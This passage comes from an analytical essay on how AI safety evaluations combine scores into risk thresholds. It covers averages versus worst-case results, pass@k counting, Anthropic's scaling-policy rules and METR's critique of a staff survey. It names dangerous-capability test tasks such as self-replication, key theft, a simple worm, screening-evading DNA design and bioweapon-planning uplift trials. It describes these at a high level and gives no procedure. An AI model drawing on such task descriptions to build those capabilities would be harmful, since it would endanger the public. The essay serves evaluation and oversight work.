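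Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts rate each plan, then averaged the ratings. Averaging makes sense when experts differ only by chance. It makes less sense when one expert has noticed a fatal flaw that the others missed, since the plan then doesn't work at all. The study therefore brought in another expert when ratings were far apart, for example by 30 percentage points or more on a plan's chance of success.

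Three chemistry ratings are too few to tell how much of the disagreement is noise. An evaluator would learn more from reading the conversations behind the two high ratings than from averaging all three.

### Which requests matter

Averages can also hide differences between the requests that people send. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

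A system with a better pass rate can do more harm. Suppose one system fails on 4% of requests and each failure does 1 unit of harm, while another fails on 2% and each failure does 10 units. The second has the better pass rate but does five times as much harm per request. Averaging severity grades may not solve this, because a response graded 4 may do far more than twice the harm of one graded 2.

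The review's method, which weights failure rates by how common each kind of request is, also shows which failures users meet most often. The table breaks down the earlier Claude 3 Haiku example by category.

| Category | Failure rate | Share of queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
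| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is recalculated from the shares as printed. The review's own results are equivalent to about 1,150 failures for violence and 120 for sexual content, because of the apparent swap mentioned earlier. The mistake changes both the total and the category with the most failures, which is sexual content in the table (85% of failures) but violence in the published results (90%).

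Accounting for severity could change the result again. If a failure involving violence or extremism did ten times as much harm as any other failure, that category would account for 63% of the harm in the table, though only 14% of the failures.

Weighting scores by real use corrects the mix of requests, but it is better for estimating the risk of accidental exposure than of deliberate misuse. Someone seeking help with an attack doesn't send a typical mix of requests, and may keep rephrasing one request until the system answers. That person would barely change the share of each type of request in a large sample of conversations, but could account for much of the harm.

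### Comparing the worst responses

Evaluators can also look directly at a system's worst responses. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. SHARP combines these four scores, h₁ to h₄, into one risk score:

L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

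Abhishek and colleagues report the mean of L over all prompts and over each model's worst 5%, or about 45 prompts. Five of the models show the pattern. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Mean risk score | Mean of the worst 5% | Share of total score from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
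| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst responses, but in their published results for 11 models, those with similar means also have similar worst responses. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places when the models are ranked by their worst 5% of responses instead of the mean, and they differ by just 8%. From the lowest-risk model to the highest-risk one, the mean rises about 14-fold, while the average of the worst responses rises only fivefold.

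The worst responses are still worth examining separately, because 5% of the prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score. Its low mean describes most conversations well but gives little idea of the bad ones.

SHARP's results also contain a small averaging error. The formula 1 − e^(−L) converts the risk score L back to a combined harm score between 0 and 1, and its curve is concave. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's worst 5%, converting the mean risk score gives 0.815, while Abhishek and colleagues' average of the converted scores is 0.772. Averaging first therefore overstates the harm score by about 6%, which is the direction Jensen's inequality predicts. SHARP doesn't treat these scores as real probabilities of harm, so the error can't be used to assess a risk threshold.

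SHARP gives extra weight to the most severe judge. If three judges score a response 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the ordinary mean is 0.4, but SHARP's method gives 0.6. This is the substitution mean for an exponential harm curve, and it treats disagreement between judges as if it were real variation. That may be a sensible precaution when one judge has detected something the others missed, but if that judge is wrong, the method counts the error as risk.

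Selecting the worst 5% adds to this problem because responses that the judges scored too harshly are more likely to be in that group. The group may also include unusually bad answers to prompts that a model normally handles well. Rerunning the 45 worst prompts and scoring the new responses would show how much of the apparent risk remains.

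## What developers' published threshold rules do

Anthropic has sometimes compared a system's average score with a threshold. It has also counted tasks, taken the best of several runs and required a pass on every test, sometimes all in the same document. These choices can decide whether a system stays below a threshold. Amazon's test for material uplift in attack planning also starts from an average, but other developers may combine scores differently.

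### Anthropic's first autonomy rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, sorted systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. One way a system could reach ASL-3 was by showing an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The policy set the threshold for this ability at a "50% aggregate success rate" on a set of tasks, which appears to be an average.

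In practice, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, according to its *Claude 3 Model Card*. The warning level was a pass on at least half of five tasks, which means at least three. The tasks included stealing customers' access keys through a database flaw and writing a simple worm that spreads between undefended machines. Claude 3 Opus failed at least three tasks, so it stayed below the warning level.

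An invented example shows how much the counting matters. Suppose a system attempts each of five tasks ten times.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% |
| 90% | almost 100% |
| 15% | 80% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 0% | 0% |
| **Mean: 40%** | **Mean: 64%** |

A rule that set the threshold at a mean success rate of 50% would clear this system. The best-of-ten rule would probably stop it, because the system's expected pass rate with ten attempts per task is 64%.

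The 40% figure is how often the system succeeds, and the 64% figure is the share of tasks it can do at least once in ten tries, so the difference between them isn't an averaging error. An evaluator would make an averaging error by putting the 40% mean into the formula for pass@10, which gives 99% instead of 64%.

Chance also affects the result. The example system would pass fewer than three tasks in 12% of evaluations. Anthropic sometimes made fewer than ten attempts when a model kept failing to make progress. With only five attempts at each task, the example system would pass fewer than three tasks 34% of the time. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty too. A model that could pass 60% of all tasks of this kind would pass two or fewer of five randomly chosen ones 32% of the time.

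Even so, the counting rule was more cautious than a threshold of a 50% average would have been. Two tasks can account for at most 20 of the 50 possible successes, so any model that succeeded in more than 40% of its attempts must have passed a third task. A model could also reach the warning level by succeeding once at each of three tasks, an average of 6%.

Anthropic used other kinds of rules for other risks in the same year. One of its biology rules required people without expert knowledge to be, on average, more than 25% more accurate on weapons-related questions with the model than with Google alone. The cybersecurity rule required at least one success in five attempts in at least two of six categories, and security researchers also had to judge that the model had shown real insight. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one task, but the researchers read its work and weren't worried, because it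 had needed substantial hints.

### The 2025 rules

Anthropic had many more tests by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how it combined results in six of them.

| Test | What would reach the threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing hard software bugs | Mean of ten runs above 50% of 42 problems | 16.6 problems (40%) | No |
| Speeding up a model-training program | Average speed-up of at least 4 times | 3.0 times | No |
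| AI research tasks | Weighted average score of 0.6 | 0.355 | No |
| Removing near-duplicate data | At least 20% of runs score 80% or more | 33% of runs | Yes |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Full success for at least one of ten pathogens | None | No |
| Laboratory knowledge | Human level or better on all four question sets | Three of four | No |

The first three rules average before applying a threshold. For the software problems, the capability that Anthropic wanted to rule out was reliably completing most tasks that would take a junior engineer two to eight hours. An average doesn't measure reliability, but a low enough average can rule it out. Suppose "reliably" means at least 80% of the time. A system that was reliable on 22 of the 42 problems would then average at least 17.6, and Opus 4 averaged 16.6. (The margin is only one problem, which is about as much as chance could shift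 the average of ten runs.)

The threshold itself was too high to give that assurance. A system that succeeded 80% of the time on 26 problems and never on the others would solve 20.8 problems on average, just under the threshold of 21, although it would be reliable on 62% of the problems. By Markov's inequality, if a system's mean success rate is μ, the share of tasks on which it succeeds at least a fraction r of the time can't exceed μ/r. To rule out 80% reliability on more than half of the tasks, the threshold for the mean would have to be 40%.

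In the test on duplicate data, whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold depended on the rule. The model had to write a program that finds nearly identical lines in a file, and its score combined how many of the duplicates the program found with how many of its finds were correct. A run counted as a success if it scored above 80%, and Anthropic set the limit at 20% of runs. Opus 4 exceeded that limit, with 15 of its 46 runs (33%) scoring above 80%. Its median score was 76.2%, so a rule that compared the median with 80% would have put it below the threshold.

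The result reversed in the other direction on the training program. Both new models' best runs beat the expert's fourfold speed-up, but their average speed-ups were 3.0 and 1.9, so both stayed below the threshold. The best run is arguably more relevant here, because a developer could run the model many times, time each program and keep the fastest.

Opus 4 had to match people on all four sets of laboratory questions to reach the threshold, and it fell short because it was bad at reading figures. That requirement makes sense if every skill is necessary and the model must work alone. But someone using the model could read the figures and leave the rest to it, in which case the three strong results matter more than the weak one.

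In one trial, Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of two groups' average scores. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and experts from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The group with only the internet averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and one of five times or more a significant additional risk.

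The first group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 means the second group averaged 70%. A group of ten would have that average if seven people wrote perfect plans and three scored zero, or if everyone scored 70% and no plan was complete. An uplift of five was impossible, because even perfect plans from everyone would have given an uplift of only four.

Although Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. It released Opus 4 with them as a precaution. Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70, kept the ordinary safeguards.

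### From fixed cut-offs to overall judgement

A cut-off fixed in advance protects a developer against its own incentives. Anthropic explained in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had set cut-offs for test results in advance partly so that pressure to release a product wouldn't weaken its standards. It accepted that the cut-offs might be crude or arbitrary, and said it wanted better ways to combine different kinds of evidence.

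Two years later, the company relied much less on cut-offs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, explains that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify which evaluations will show that a system has crossed a threshold. The policy still describes dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon. But every three to six months, Anthropic now assesses them in a risk report that considers a system's capabilities together with its safeguards and the ways it might cause harm.

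An overall judgement can take account of uneven scores, several tries or one unusually skilled user, which a fixed average can't. But it makes an averaging error harder for outsiders to find. Anyone can calculate what the cut-off in the rule for the 42 software problems would miss. If a panel reads the same results and concludes that the risk is low, outsiders can't tell whether it gave more weight to the average or to the best runs.

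In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up research. In September, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt the score, but Anthropic couldn't have considered them under a fixed rule.

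### A doubling in the pace of progress

The new policy keeps one numerical test. In February, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because readers could take it to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity.

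The difference is large if progress rises more slowly than research effort. For example, if progress is proportional to the square root of effort, doubling everyone's productivity would speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace would take four times the productivity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that overall AI capabilities improve at double the usual rate, in a way that automation could plausibly explain and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. That progress must span at least three generations of models,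 so a single unusual release can't set the baseline.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years, which is nine times nine, or an 81-fold gain. The gain therefore grows exponentially with the rate, so averaging yearly gains can mislead.

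Suppose the gain is the usual ninefold in one year and 153-fold in the next. The total gain is 1,377-fold, equivalent to about 37-fold in each year, or about 1.6 times the usual rate. The mean of the two gains is 81-fold, which would imply twice the usual rate in both years. Averaging the gains overstates the pace because the exponential curve is convex. Averaging their logarithms gives the right rate.

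The definition of the threshold also leaves open how to combine skills into "aggregate" capabilities. Suppose the skills that matter for AI research carry a tenth of the weight. If they improve at five times the usual rate and all other skills improve as before, the total improves at only 1.4 times the usual rate. An average over many skills could therefore improve at well below double the usual rate while the most relevant skills accelerate sharply. Anthropic could still judge that the models had met the other condition, the ability to replace its researchers.

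### METR's objections to the survey

The evidence for overall judgements has sometimes been thin. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR explains in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

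The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five never directly gave the lower answer, so the final count was 15 people who thought the chance was below 50% and one without a clear answer.

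METR considered the coarse answers a significant problem because they would fit any risk from 0% to 50%. The survey would give the same result if all 15 people thought the chance was 1% or if all 15 thought it was 49%.

The problem here is that the survey turned each person's estimate into a yes or no at 50% before combining the answers. A 40% chance is far more worrying than a 1% chance, but both count as "unlikely". Expected harm is proportional to the probability, so it would be better to ask everyone for a percentage and average the replies. METR recommended allowing any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%.

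METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI could help with their work, because its own experiments had found them badly calibrated. More precise answers wouldn't correct that poor calibration. METR considered three other issues minor: the small number of people surveyed, and the survey's wording and follow-up messages, which could have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable.

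METR also objected to the threshold itself. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress before it reached that point, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. In that case, the harm curve would start to rise below Anthropic's threshold.

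METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but on other evidence. Its own tests pointed the same way, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than its method. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.)

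### The case for simple averages

Average scores are more stable than scores from single runs. On the 42 software problems, a single run's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of up to about three problems. Averaging ten runs reduces that to about one.

Average scores are also easier to compare than best results, which depend on the number of attempts. A system with a 10% chance of success on every task would solve 41% of them with five attempts each and 96% with 30. In its tests of Opus 4, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts on virology tasks and success within 30 attempts on cybersecurity tasks, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

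Acting on the worst result creates false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do so. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores has a similar effect. To be cautious, Anthropic tested several versions of each model during training and gave its decision-makers a report of all their scores. If five versions are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Such errors may be acceptable when a false alarm only leads to more testing, but they make trends harder to measure.

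On a set of difficult questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised this to 0.81. Anthropic also defended the mean as more faithful, because an attacker wouldn't be able to tell which of the 30 answers was right.

This is a good argument, but it applies only when answers are hard to check. If an attacker could recognise the right answer, 0.81 would be closer to what they could get from the model. By the same reasoning, the average was the wrong choice for the training program, because anyone could measure which version was fastest.

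### The case for reporting distributions

The main argument for publishing the whole distribution of scores is that a single average can't measure the risk of both harms that require success on every task and harms that require success on only one.

A distribution gives a developer more freedom to choose a favourable figure afterwards, the danger that fixed cut-offs were meant to reduce. But a developer can commit in advance to a rule about a distribution as easily as to one about an average. The one-sentence rule for duplicate data, for example, required the share of runs above 80% to stay under 20%.

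Such a rule needs many runs. Sonnet 4 passed the 80% mark in 8 of 29 runs, or 28%, which reached the threshold. A model whose true share of runs above the mark is exactly 20% would do at least that well 21% of the time. A developer could reduce such false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more models that are over the threshold.

Publishing everything also has drawbacks. Anthropic withholds some weapons-related thresholds and results because they are sensitive, although it shares its full assessment with outside testers. For those tests, reviewers could check whether the average misstates the risk without the public seeing the scores.

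### When a cautious cut-off covers the error

A developer who prefers a simple average can set the cut-off low enough to allow for uneven scores. How low depends on the harm curve and on how much the developer knows about the spread of scores.

In the cyberattack that needs three successful steps, a 10% limit on the chance of damage means a cut-off of about 46% for the success rate per step, if the system is equally good against every target. If success rates vary symmetrically between targets with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the cut-off for the mean has to fall to about 38%. The system that averaged 40%, whose true chance of damage was 11.2%, would exceed this lower cut-off.

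If the developer knows nothing about the spread, only a cut-off of 10% is safe, since a system with that average might always succeed against a tenth of targets and never against the rest. That cut-off would also stop a system that succeeded 10% of the time against every target, even though its chance of causing damage is 0.1%. Even a rough upper limit on the spread would therefore prevent many false alarms.

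When one success in several tries against the same target is enough, the cut-off needs no extra margin for spread in success rates. The chance of at least one success is a concave function of the success rate, so for a given mean it is highest when all the rates are equal. But the cut-off must still be very low. To keep the chance of at least one success in ten tries under 10%, the mean success rate has to stay below about 1%, so a 50% cut-off would be far too high, however even the scores were.

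A cut-off based on earlier systems' average scores and the harm they caused would already allow for the usual spread in scores, just as a power curve fitted to averaged wind data allows for the usual variation in wind speed. Only a system with more uneven scores than those systems would need extra margin.

A margin set aside for one problem can't also cover another. Anthropic built extra room into its early thresholds because testers might not have drawn out everything a model could do. Suppose a developer lowers the cut-off in the cyberattack example from 46% to 38% to allow for this. If better prompting then raises success rates by 8 points against every target, no margin is left for differences between targets. A system that scored just under 38% in testing would then average about 46%, and with a standard deviation of 20 points, its chance of causing damage would be about 15%.
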